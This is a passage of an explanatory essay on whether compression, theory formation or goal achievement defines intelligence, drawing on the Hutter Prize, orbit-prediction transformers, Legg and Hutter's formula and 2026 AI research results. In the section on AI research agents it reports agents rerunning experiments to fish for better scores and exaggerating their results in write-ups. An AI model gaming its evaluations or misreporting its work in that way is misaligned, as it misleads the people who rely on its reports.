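|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Small network (3.2 million parameters) | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla (70 billion parameters) | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

The abstract of the same work gives better figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech. By either set of figures, a model trained mainly on text compressed images better than PNG and sound better than FLAC. The small network did well on Wikipedia but more than doubled the size of the images and recordings, because it made confident predictions that were wrong. Chinchilla's parameters stayed fixed during the test, so it must have picked up the regularities of each image or sound from the earlier part of the same chunk.

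#### Should the size of the model count?

These figures leave out the size of the model, which the Hutter Prize rules would count. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla occupies 140 gigabytes, so including it brings the compressed size of the one-gigabyte text to about 14,008% of the original.

Hutter has a strong reason for counting the decompressor's size, since a contestant could otherwise hide the answers in the program and send an empty file. But the rule also excludes the kind of system that has driven recent progress in AI. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* calculates that if a model is one terabyte larger than its rival and saves an extra 0.01 bits per byte of text, it makes up for its size only after compressing about 800 terabytes. Entrants to the prize try to save every byte. For example, *cmix-obias*, a submission descended from the 2024 winner, adds a neural correction to its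 predictions using weights that take up 23,002 bytes.

There are two other ways to prevent cheating. One is to make the network learn during compression. It starts untrained and predicts each piece of the file before learning from it. The receiver repeats the same training, so the decompressor needs only the short learning program, not the finished weights. Hutter accepts this method and reports that large networks have achieved record results with it, though too slowly for his time limit. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* proposes the other way, which is to test models on text written after they were trained, such as next year's changes to Wikipedia.

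Testing a system on unfamiliar data is enough to show whether it has found patterns or merely stored answers. Chinchilla was trained on web text, code and books, so it could hardly have memorised the photographs.

### Do better compressors have greater abilities?

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined whether language models that compress better also do better at other tasks. They measured how many bits per character 31 public models needed to encode web pages, Python code and mathematics papers, all recent enough that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. They compared the results with scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematical reasoning.

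Fewer bits per character went with higher benchmark scores. The correlation between the two averages was −0.93, and it was around −0.95 within each of the three areas. Average bits per character accounted for about 86% of the variation in average scores, far more than mental speed accounts for in IQ. On average, scores differed from the straight-line prediction by only about three percentage points.

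The relationship depended on matching the text to the task. It was much weaker when Huang and colleagues used compression of web pages to predict mathematical ability, or compression of computer code to predict knowledge and common sense. They also left three Qwen models out of the mathematics calculation, because their training data had apparently included benchmark questions and they scored higher than their compression would predict. Leaving them out was reasonable, but their scores show that benchmark results can improve without better compression.

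Huang and colleagues tested only base models, which have been through the first stage of training but not the later ones. They cited a common belief that the later stages change a model's intelligence little. Evidence from 2026 contradicts this belief. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies use perplexity as a common measure of their models' capability. Perplexity is another way of expressing code length. An average code length of one bit per token corresponds to a perplexity of 2, the same uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

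According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's private code, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss had fallen to about 0.76. This supports a connection between compression and ability. But Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied by comparing two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which both have a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The difference came from later training, in which developers reward a model for good outputs. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race* (2026), Kaplan also argued that companies could game perplexity, and Anthropic prefers to compare models on several measures at once.

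Even a perfect correlation across language models would not make compression the definition of intelligence. Huang and colleagues used benchmark scores as a substitute for intelligence, so they found that compression predicts benchmark scores, and they tested only language models. The 2024 Hutter Prize winner, a different kind of program, reduces enwik9 to 11.1% of its size, slightly better than the 11.3% that Delétang and colleagues report for a one-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. The conditions differed, since the prize winner learns from the whole file as it goes and Chinchilla was given only short chunks. Still, nobody would expect the two programs to do equally well on an exam. As with mental speed and IQ, a measure that ranks similar systems well may be of little use for judging a system with a different design.

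### Measuring whole systems in bits

Many current AI systems are agents, which combine a language model with tools, documents and feedback from their surroundings. Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic System as Compressor*, extend the measurement from the model to the whole system. For a fixed task, they count the bits needed to specify the right output before and after adding a component. The difference is the component's value in bits.

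One test used 6,005 chess moves from 100 games. A language model that treated the games as ordinary text needed 9.83 bits per move. When a conventional program listed the legal moves and the system assigned probabilities only to those, the figure fell to 6.55 bits. In another test, the system answered questions with or without documents. The correct answer required an average of 24.46 bits when the search for documents failed and 6.17 bits when it succeeded. Irrelevant documents helped very little (21.52 bits), but a mixture of relevant and irrelevant documents was nearly as good as relevant ones alone (7.34 bits).

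The method can detect progress that a success rate would miss. If adding a component raises a system's chance of success from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰, the system still fails almost every time, but it needs 90 fewer bits. Qin and Zhang describe their experiments as small and exploratory, and warn against drawing general conclusions about deployed systems from the numbers.

The results are also hard to interpret because sender and receiver share the tools, so the tools don't add to the message length. If one of the tools were a list of the correct answers, the message length would fall to almost zero and the system would look brilliant. In the chess test, the improvement came from a simple program that has the rules built in. Qin and Zhang accept that their results depend on the task, the tools and the available computation. The figures therefore show how much a system can do with its tools, but not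 whether it found the patterns itself or someone supplied them.

### Patterns that are useless for action

Code length counts every bit equally, regardless of its importance to a reader. Hutter mentions that typing errors such as *y* for *z* depend on the keyboard and so on the writer's country, so a compressor could save space by learning which Wikipedia articles are likely to contain them. This pattern is real but useless to almost anyone who consults an encyclopedia. One digit in a medical article may decide whether a dose is safe, but predicting it wrongly may add no more to the code length than an unexpected comma would.

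Hutter replies that all contestants face the same noise, that this noise takes up little space, and that nobody can be sure in advance which details will be useful. This is a fair defence of the contest but a weaker one of the definition, because people and animals have limited time and memory, and much of their intelligence lies in ignoring what doesn't matter to them.

Some examples of seemingly useless compression count only the length of the model and leave out the length of what is expressed with it. Queloz and Beckmann discuss the Sheffer stroke, written ↑, which means "not both". Logicians can define "and", "or", "not" and "if" with this symbol alone, and can derive all of propositional logic from a single axiom. But "A or B" then becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B), and longer statements become unreadable. Minimum description length adds the length of the model to the length of the statements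 written with it, so it does not favour the Sheffer stroke for everyday reasoning, where the longer statements outweigh the savings from a shorter model.

It cannot deal with the typing errors in the same way, because learning them shortens the total. To exclude them, someone has to decide which features of the data are worth preserving. Qin and Zhang did this with short stories. An exact copy of a story took an average of 445.5 bits. The average fell to 127.5 bits when they let the system try 64 summaries and accepted any version that a language model judged equivalent in meaning. The system needed more bits as they tightened the standard from keeping the characters to keeping the conflict, the events and the ending.

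The experimenters set the standard, but an agent acting for itself would need goals to supply one. Hutter himself describes intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and he and Shane Legg turned that idea into a formal measure. In his theory, an agent uses compression to make predictions and a separate rule for maximising utility to choose actions based on them.

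## Theory formation

Kepler's laws are enough for an agent that only needs to know where Mars will be next year. Each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. The line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The square of the planet's orbital period, *T*, is proportional to the cube of *a*, half the length of the ellipse. These laws summarise thousands of observations, and they also hold for Uranus, which nobody recognised as a planet until 1781.

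Isaac Newton's theory covers far more. According to his law of gravitation, two bodies of masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r attract each other with a force

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where G is a constant. Together with Newton's laws of motion, this yields Kepler's ellipses, but it also applies to things that are not planets. The moon pulls harder on the near side of the Earth than on the far side, and the difference raises tides. This difference shrinks with the cube of the distance. The sun therefore raises tides less than half as high as the moon's, although it pulls on the Earth almost 180 times as hard. Kepler thought that comets moved in straight lines. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to argue that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were a single object, and correctly predicted its return.

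Newton's theory also predicts the effects of changes that nobody has observed. Kepler could only measure the ratio of T² to a³, whereas Newton's theory shows that it equals 4π²/GM, where M is the mass of the sun. A planet at the same distance from a star four times as massive would therefore complete its orbit in half the time. Newton also worked out that a cannonball fired fast enough from a high mountain would circle the Earth, more than two centuries before anyone launched a satellite.

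Newton's theory explains the pattern in Kepler's laws and also corrects it. Planets attract one another, so none follows the exact ellipse that Kepler's laws describe. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Aim of Science* (1957) that nobody could have reached Newton's theory just by generalising from Kepler's laws, because it contradicts them in detail.

The difference between a pattern and a theory is a matter of degree. Kepler's laws explain little about why planets move as they do, Newton's explain more, and Einstein's general relativity explains more still. Newton declined to guess why masses attract, and physicists now treat his law as an approximation to Einstein's theory. A practical way to compare such accounts is to ask how many changes to the situation each can cover.

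### Three accounts of how theories arise

By the 1840s, Uranus was straying from its calculated path. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it and calculated where to look, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan does not exist. Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 with a new theory of gravity.

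The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called this kind of reasoning abduction. Someone observes a surprising fact, notices that it would be unsurprising if a certain hypothesis were true, and concludes that there is reason to suspect it is true. They then use deduction to work out what else should follow from the hypothesis, and induction to check it. Peirce thought that only abduction introduces new ideas, and he considered Kepler's work on the orbit of Mars the finest example of it. In Peirce's view, Kepler had to think of trying an ellipse before he could find that it fit the data.

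Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that the hypothesis already appears in the premises of Peirce's inference. Abduction therefore explains why a hypothesis is worth testing, but not how anyone thinks of it. Peirce himself attributed new hypotheses to a natural tendency to guess well, reasoning that random guessing among countless hypotheses would almost never succeed.

Popper denied that there is any logic of discovery. In his account, people start with a problem, propose a bold conjecture and try to refute it, which leaves them with a better problem. It doesn't matter where the conjecture comes from. The proposed planet Vulcan was a respectable conjecture because astronomers could refute it by searching and finding nothing.

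The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that we can reject most conjectures without an experiment, because good explanations are hard to vary. The Greeks explained winter by the grief of the goddess Demeter, but another god with another motive would have explained it just as well. The explanation that the Earth's axis is tilted is harder to alter, and it implies that the hemispheres have opposite seasons. In his essay *Creative Blocks* (2012), Deutsch argued that artificial general intelligence requires a program that can create explanations, and that extrapolating from past experience will not produce them.

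A third account treats theory formation as compression with a richer set of hypotheses. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai et al., 2026) calls compression a universal principle for learning the structure of data. Unlike gzip, Solomonoff's method includes programs that simulate gravity among its hypotheses. Kepler's laws may compress planetary positions alone about as well as Newton's, but if the data also contain tides and comets, Newton's law of gravitation replaces several separate patterns. Adding Neptune also improved compression, since a few numbers for its mass and orbit removed prediction errors across decades of observations of Uranus.

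#### Where they disagree

The compression account does not allow for a wholly new idea, because it lists every possible theory from the beginning and learning only changes their weights. Wang and Ji (2025) object in *AGI as Second Being* that Newton's laws came from new structures, "not mere refinement of compression". For real novelty, they require a system to introduce a structure absent from the earlier framework and to give a reason why the new structure accounts better for experience.

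A defender of compression can reply that the new structure is also a program, and that its advantage is a shorter description of the data. This is a good reply about finished theories, but it doesn't explain how anyone finds them. There are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, so no one could find even a very short theory by trying them all. For this search, Peirce's question about good guessing becomes which programs to try first.

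The accounts also differ over probability. Popper held that the better theory is often the less probable one. Since every circle is an ellipse, the hypothesis that planets move in circles cannot be more probable than the hypothesis that they move in ellipses, but it is simpler and easier to refute. Solomonoff's prior, by contrast, gives simpler hypotheses more weight. The conflict is partly only apparent, because Popper compares whole families of curves, while Solomonoff compares fully specified ones, and a particular circle takes fewer numbers to describe than a particular ellipse. But they do disagree about evidence. Successful predictions raise a theory's weight relative to its rivals in Solomonoff's method, whereas Popper thought that passing a test shows only that the theory has not yet been refuted.

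Causes are a harder problem for the compression account. A falling barometer usually precedes a storm. A record of both can describe the barometer first and then the storm given the barometer, or the reverse, with the same ideal code length. But only one account of the causes correctly implies that pushing the needle down will not bring rain. A compressor can learn this from records of people interfering with barometers, or from wider knowledge of the weather, but not from the barometer and storm records alone. Theory formation therefore often requires experiments, and a system that only receives data cannot choose them.

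### A transformer trained on orbits

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's theory. The researchers trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, on the coordinates of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. The network, which had 109 million parameters, learned to predict the next position. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the last position.

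Vafa and colleagues looked at how the network generalised from a few examples of something new, because Kepler's laws and Newton's would both pass a test on more orbits. Any finite set of examples can be continued in many ways, so the way a learner continues them reveals its built-in assumptions, or inductive bias. A learner that had acquired Newton's theory should easily learn quantities that depend on mass, position and velocity.

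They therefore trained the network further to predict the force on each planet, giving it the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system's orbits. Its predictions for the other points were poor. In a larger test, they trained it on forces from about 9,000 simulated systems. They then applied symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance. A simple comparison method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law all five times, so the task was feasible.

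Vafa and colleagues found a similar result with the board game Othello. Networks trained on game records almost always chose legal moves. When the researchers then trained such networks to reconstruct the board, the networks often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right set of legal moves. They had learned little about the board beyond what the original task required.

The orbit experiment is limited because its simulation left out the attraction between planets, so every planet followed an exact ellipse. Because Kepler's pattern was enough to fit the data, training did not reward the network for learning Newton's theory.

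Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced another part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin like a separate word, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that the network would learn to correct small errors. They then varied how many past positions the network received and checked which quantities they could read from its internal activity, on a scale where 1 means a perfect reading.

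| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

The network fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, when it was given a long history of positions, and calculated forces, as Newton did, when it was given only two. The Keplerian version predicted better over long periods because it was less sensitive to noise, so a developer who judged the two by predictive accuracy would have discarded the Newtonian version.

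A transformer can represent Newton's law, but Liu and colleagues supplied the restriction that led it to do so. They knew that Newtonian motion depends only on the present state and that they should look for forces. They acknowledge that an independent "AI physicist" would also need to find the law in its own activity and write it down.

These networks were trained only on coordinates, so the results don't transfer directly to current language models, which have also been trained on physics textbooks. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each model the path of a planet and the size of the force at 10 of 450 points, without revealing that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions were poor. Any of these models could have recited Newton's law, but they failed to recognize that it applied. A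 current agent can write code and run a symbolic regression, so it might not fail in the same way. For current models too, accurate prediction is weak evidence of a theory until someone tests the system with a new kind of question.

### Felin and Holweg's argument

In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), the management scholars Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg argue that the difference between people and AI goes deeper than the choice of training data. They think human cognition starts from theories and looks forward, while AI relies on past data. A language model learns which statements are common in past text. One trained on everything written up to the early seventeenth century would have put the Earth at the centre of the universe, as many authors did, and contradicted Galileo.

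They argue that people can believe something that the existing data do not support and then act to produce the missing evidence. Their main example is the Wright brothers. Around 1900, eminent scientists doubted that heavier-than-air machines would fly, and well-funded attempts had failed. The Wrights divided the problem into lift, propulsion and control. They knew from their theory that they needed accurate data on lift, so when the published figures proved unreliable, they built a wind tunnel and measured it themselves.

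The Wright brothers' success is an example chosen in hindsight, and many other people have trusted a theory against the data and been wrong, such as the inventors of perpetual motion machines. The Wrights also had evidence for their theory, since they had seen birds and gliders fly. They gave this evidence more weight than the number of failures, and a system that reasons about causes could do the same.

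Another reply is that the argument fits the first stage of training much better than the later ones. When developers reward a model for proofs that pass a mechanical check, the training does not favor the majority's opinion. A case in the autumn of 2026 resembled the one about Galileo, except that the machine contradicted the majority.

### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

The case concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the goal is to make each of *n* variables true or false so that a list of conditions is satisfied. Each condition mentions three of the variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, but researchers had found methods that take about 1.31ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implied that this base could never come arbitrarily close to 1. A large body of work in computer science assumed the hypothesis to show that other problems are hard.

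The hypothesis is false. The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026) that OpenAI released a refutation by its AI on October 26, with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic published another, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input. A model that could only repeat the prevailing view in its training data would not have done this, so Felin and Holweg's argument fails as a general claim about what AI can discover.

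The second result concerns operators, which are roughly matrices with infinitely many rows and columns. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on a separable complex Hilbert space, a standard kind of infinite-dimensional space, has a nontrivial invariant subspace. This is a closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, that the operator maps into itself. On December 2, Anthropic published a five-page paper by Claude with a counterexample. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

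In November, mathematicians also proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of AI. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. Their positions determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

#### New concepts or powerful search?

Two older results illustrate the difference. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map by having a computer check well over a thousand cases. The computer searched using concepts that people had supplied. In the 1830s, Évariste Galois explained why some equations can't be solved by a formula of the usual kind by studying the symmetries of their solutions. Mathematicians have since used the resulting concept of a group in many other problems.

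The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis seems to have involved more than checking many cases. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, so it contained an idea that people could understand and rework. Whether that idea is a new concept depends on whether it helps with other problems. Two companies' models succeeded in the same month, which suggests that existing techniques had brought the answer within reach, though it may only mean that the models are similar.

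For the invariant subspace problem, people had already supplied the definitions and a precedent, since Per Enflo and Charles Read had built operators without invariant subspaces in other kinds of space. The five-page counterexample is too short to be a giant check of cases, but its brevity also suggests that existing mathematical language was nearly sufficient to express it. It looks more like an inventive construction within an existing framework than a new framework.

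The Riemann hypothesis is the most likely of the three to have required new concepts, since many mathematicians had expected a proof to need them. But people and AI both contributed to the proof, so its conceptual parts are evidence about AI only if the AI supplied them, which the truth of the theorem does not show.

Wang and Ji's two conditions suggest looking for a definition that nobody had used before and an improvement that the definition brings. Mathematicians could measure the improvement by adding the definition to a library of formal proofs and seeing how many other proofs become shorter. A record of the model's attempts would also help. Trying thousands of combinations of known lemmas would indicate search, while reformulating the problem in a way that made the rest easy would indicate a new concept.

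Similar methods exist for engineering. *InnoGym*, a benchmark of 18 tasks, scores novelty separately from improvement over the best known solution. Some agents produced novel approaches that were not robust enough to improve results much. The LessWrong post *an apple picking model for ai r and d* distinguishes shallow improvements from deep ones. An AI system made one component of a protein-structure program over 15% faster than the best human versions, and expert engineers described its strategy as "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". The post contrasts this with Muon, a training method that people developed through original research and which cut the training time of a small language model by 21%.

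All three mathematical problems came with an exact question, and a computer could check a proposed proof without understanding it. In Popper's terms, the AI had to produce conjectures and there was a nearly perfect way to criticize them, which scientific theories rarely have.

### Research without an answer key

Two experiments from 2026 tested AI agents on research where judging progress is part of the task. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a method for the later stages of training a language model, then compared their methods with one from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). In that method, a model attempts a problem, receives feedback such as an error message, reassesses its attempt in light of it and learns from the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper. Each had 3,000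 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after correcting for the fact that it slowed training. It also seemed to rely on earlier methods the model already knew. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both agents reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores, and Fable 5 described doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their write-ups exaggerated how new and useful the methods were.

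A lack of ideas was only part of the difficulty. The human method was probably in the training data of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, but neither model matched it. Astra came closest by partly reconstructing the method, while Fable 5.1 began to implement it and abandoned it after several bad results. The experiment includes only one human method, though Owen and Bye plan to add more. It also compares AI with a published success, and most human attempts to invent a training method fail too.

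In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments.

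The AI did all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, and the graders found its initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But they gave the finished papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). Twelve collaborators had estimated the chance of at least a weak accept beforehand, and their median estimate was 30%.

In these failures, the agents produced conjectures easily but tested them badly. In the study of personas, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other study, the agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, mostly on artificial data, and then argued that no solution of that kind existed. One grader called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Popper would have agreed, since a failed test refutes only the version tested.

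Criticism didn't lead the agents to better conjectures either. Their AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human graders, and their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also left more than half of their model budget unspent. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same problems, although it spent its whole budget in about two days and found more realistic data.

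The study has clear weaknesses, most of which Kirgis and colleagues point out. It covers only two questions, and the graders, who knew that an AI had written the papers, might have favoured their own approach. Some of the organisers were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Still, the reviews list specific errors that are not matters of taste.

Some evidence also supports the other side. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system that produces ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. One of its papers passed the first round of review at a workshop of a major conference. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so this is a much lower bar than the one Kirgis and colleagues set.

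Newer models may have overcome some of these weaknesses. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment in which leading models did not get better at a complex board game after 30 attempts, even with notes on what they had learned. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three newer models, Fable 5.2 and the Carbon and Neon versions of Gemini 4, got much better in the course of ten games, which no earlier model had done. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. The two research experiments are therefore good evidence of a gap between finding proofs and conducting open-ended research in mid-2026, but poor evidence that the gap will last.

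### The Wiener, Turing and Popper tests

Since a system can be strong at one part of theory formation and weak at another, a single test of intelligence may hide more than it reveals. Yi Ma, one of the authors of the textbook by Buchanan and colleagues, has proposed three separate tests with his collaborators:

- **The Wiener test**, after the founder of cybernetics, asks whether a system can correct and extend its knowledge by itself, or only takes in what its trainers supply.
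- **The Turing test**, in a new sense that has nothing to do with imitating people, asks whether a system understands abstract knowledge or has only learned its statistics.
- **The Popper test** asks whether a system can form new theories and check them.

The tests need observable criteria, especially the second, because "understands" is as vague as "intelligent". Existing experiments provide some. Improvement over repeated board games is evidence for the Wiener test. The orbit experiment is a version of the Turing test, since it tests whether a network can apply what it has learned to a different kind of question. The two research experiments resemble the Popper test, which the agents failed by the standard of a leading conference.

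That level is too high for a definition of intelligence, because most people would also fail to reach it. A person whose car won't start may suspect the battery, infer that the headlights should also be dim, and check. The suspicion is a small theory about what causes the observed facts, and checking the headlights tests it. Calculators and file compressors don't form or test theories. But when four rented machines kept crashing in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. By the everyday standard, current agents already form and test theories, although they did it badly when the question was open and no crash revealed their mistakes.

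## Definitions by goals, learning and limited resources

The main rivals to the three-part definition treat all processing, patterns and theories as means to an end. They define intelligence by that end, which may be achieving goals, learning new skills, or coping with too little knowledge and time. For example, a driver who suspects a flat battery uses that theory only as a means of getting the car started.

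In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Reasoning, planning and learning from experience usually produce this ability, but their definition requires none of them. In their view, intelligence is the effect of such capacities, and capacities that people lack might also produce it.

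### Legg and Hutter's formula

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head. If they are biased, an intelligent player eventually notices and changes the guess. The rules of the game determine what earns a reward, so the only goal the agent needs is to collect as much reward as possible.

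An agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- **π** (pi) is the agent, described as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** (mu) is an environment. The sum, Σ, covers every environment that a program can describe, including those with chance events, provided that the total reward never exceeds 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
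- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of its shortest description.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight, which halves with every additional bit.
- **Υ** (upsilon) is the agent's score.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because they regard preferring the simplest adequate hypothesis (Occam's razor) as part of intelligence. For example, people who see 2, 4, 6, 8 in an IQ test expect 10 next. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but an examiner would mark that answer wrong.

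Suppose there are only two environments, with descriptions of one bit and three bits. Their weights are 0.5 and 0.125. A specialist scores 0 in the first and 1 in the second, while a generalist scores 0.6 in both:

- Specialist: 0.5 × 0 + 0.125 × 1 = 0.125
- Generalist: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.125 × 0.6 = 0.375

Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue, an extreme specialist, with a very basic program that records which action earned the most reward after each observation. The program repeats that action 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. It would be hopeless at chess, but it ranks above Deep Blue on their measure because it can exploit simple regularities in a huge number of environments.

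Agents that look further ahead rank higher still. In one environment, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and slide down on the next turn for a larger one. An agent that only maximises its next reward stays at the bottom, even though resting twice at the start earns 3/64 and climbing then sliding earns 1/4.

Defining intelligence as pattern finding gives credit for learning useless patterns, such as the typing errors in Wikipedia. Including goals in the definition solves this problem. Legg and Hutter imagine an environment that is full of intricate relationships but gives the agent the maximum reward whatever it does. Discovering those relationships does not increase the agent's expected total reward, V.

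They also disagree with Block about his lookup-table machine. If a gigantic table of stored answers succeeded across a wide range of environments, they would call it intelligent, since they "simply do not care" how an agent gets its results.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Another machine might have a short program for the second environment in the example and a longer one for the first, which would swap the weights. The specialist would then score 0.5 and the generalist still 0.375, so their ranking would reverse even though neither agent had changed.

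Switching reference machines can change Kolmogorov complexity by up to a constant, which matters less in prediction as data accumulate. In Legg and Hutter's formula, however, the constant is in an exponent, so a difference of 2 bits multiplies an environment's weight by 4, a difference of 20 bits multiplies it by about a million, and more data does not reduce the effect. Legg and Hutter admitted that switching machines could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines.

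Leike and Hutter (2015) show how large the effect can be in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They describe an environment in which one first action brings a reward of 1 forever and the other brings 0 forever. If this environment has 99.9% of the weight, every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first action.

Leike and Hutter prove a similar result for AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score when it is built and measured with the same reference machine. With a badly chosen machine, AIXI can score almost as low as possible. Any policy that a computer can follow, even doing nothing, scores close to the maximum when measured with some reference machine. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

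A bad reference machine can also make AIXI behave badly. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior" that makes the agent almost certain that any departure from some fixed routine will bring zero reward forever. As long as the routine brings adequate reward, the agent never departs from it and so never learns that this belief is wrong. If the routine predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, the agent does worse than random guessing.

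Leike and Hutter acknowledge that such machines are unnatural choices, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. They discuss an attempt to identify natural machines by how easily other machines can simulate them, which failed because the calculation has no stable solution. Another idea is to allow only machines that a short program can translate into a standard machine, but someone still has to choose the standard.

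Any ranking of agents by intelligence requires a judgement about which environments matter. Without weights, one agent could be called more intelligent than another if it did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that this never happens across all computable environments, because for any policy there is an environment that rewards exactly the choice that policy makes and punishes a rival for choosing differently.

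Occam's razor is one such judgement, and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects it as a basis for the formula. Still, large differences are hard to reverse. A factor of four was enough in the toy example, but Deep Blue would rank above a flexible learner only on a machine that gave chess a shorter description than nearly everything simpler than chess. The measure is therefore good evidence that Deep Blue has little general intelligence, but it can't reliably rank two agents with different but comparable strengths.

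### Chollet's definition: efficiency at learning

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) also defines intelligence relative to a range of tasks, but is open about choosing that range. Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's search for a single absolute scale and uses the tasks that matter to people as the frame of reference. Within that range, he defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills and treats skill itself as only the product of intelligence.

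His main reason is that developers can make a system more skilled in two ways without making it more adaptable. They can build in the solution, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or supply so much data that the system can simply look up the most similar past situation and copy the response. OpenAI Five, which beat top human players of the video game Dota 2, had 45,000 years of practice and could play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its release to the public, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

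Chollet therefore corrects for what a system starts with and how much experience it needs. Let *S* be the shortest program that solves a task well enough in new situations, and *T* the shortest program that does perfectly in the training situations. Writing H for Kolmogorov complexity, the task's generalisation difficulty is

GD = H(S | T) / H(S)

where H(S | T) is the number of bits needed to get from *T* to *S*. The system's priors, meaning the relevant knowledge it has at the start, are

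P = [H(S) − H(S | initial system)] / H(S)

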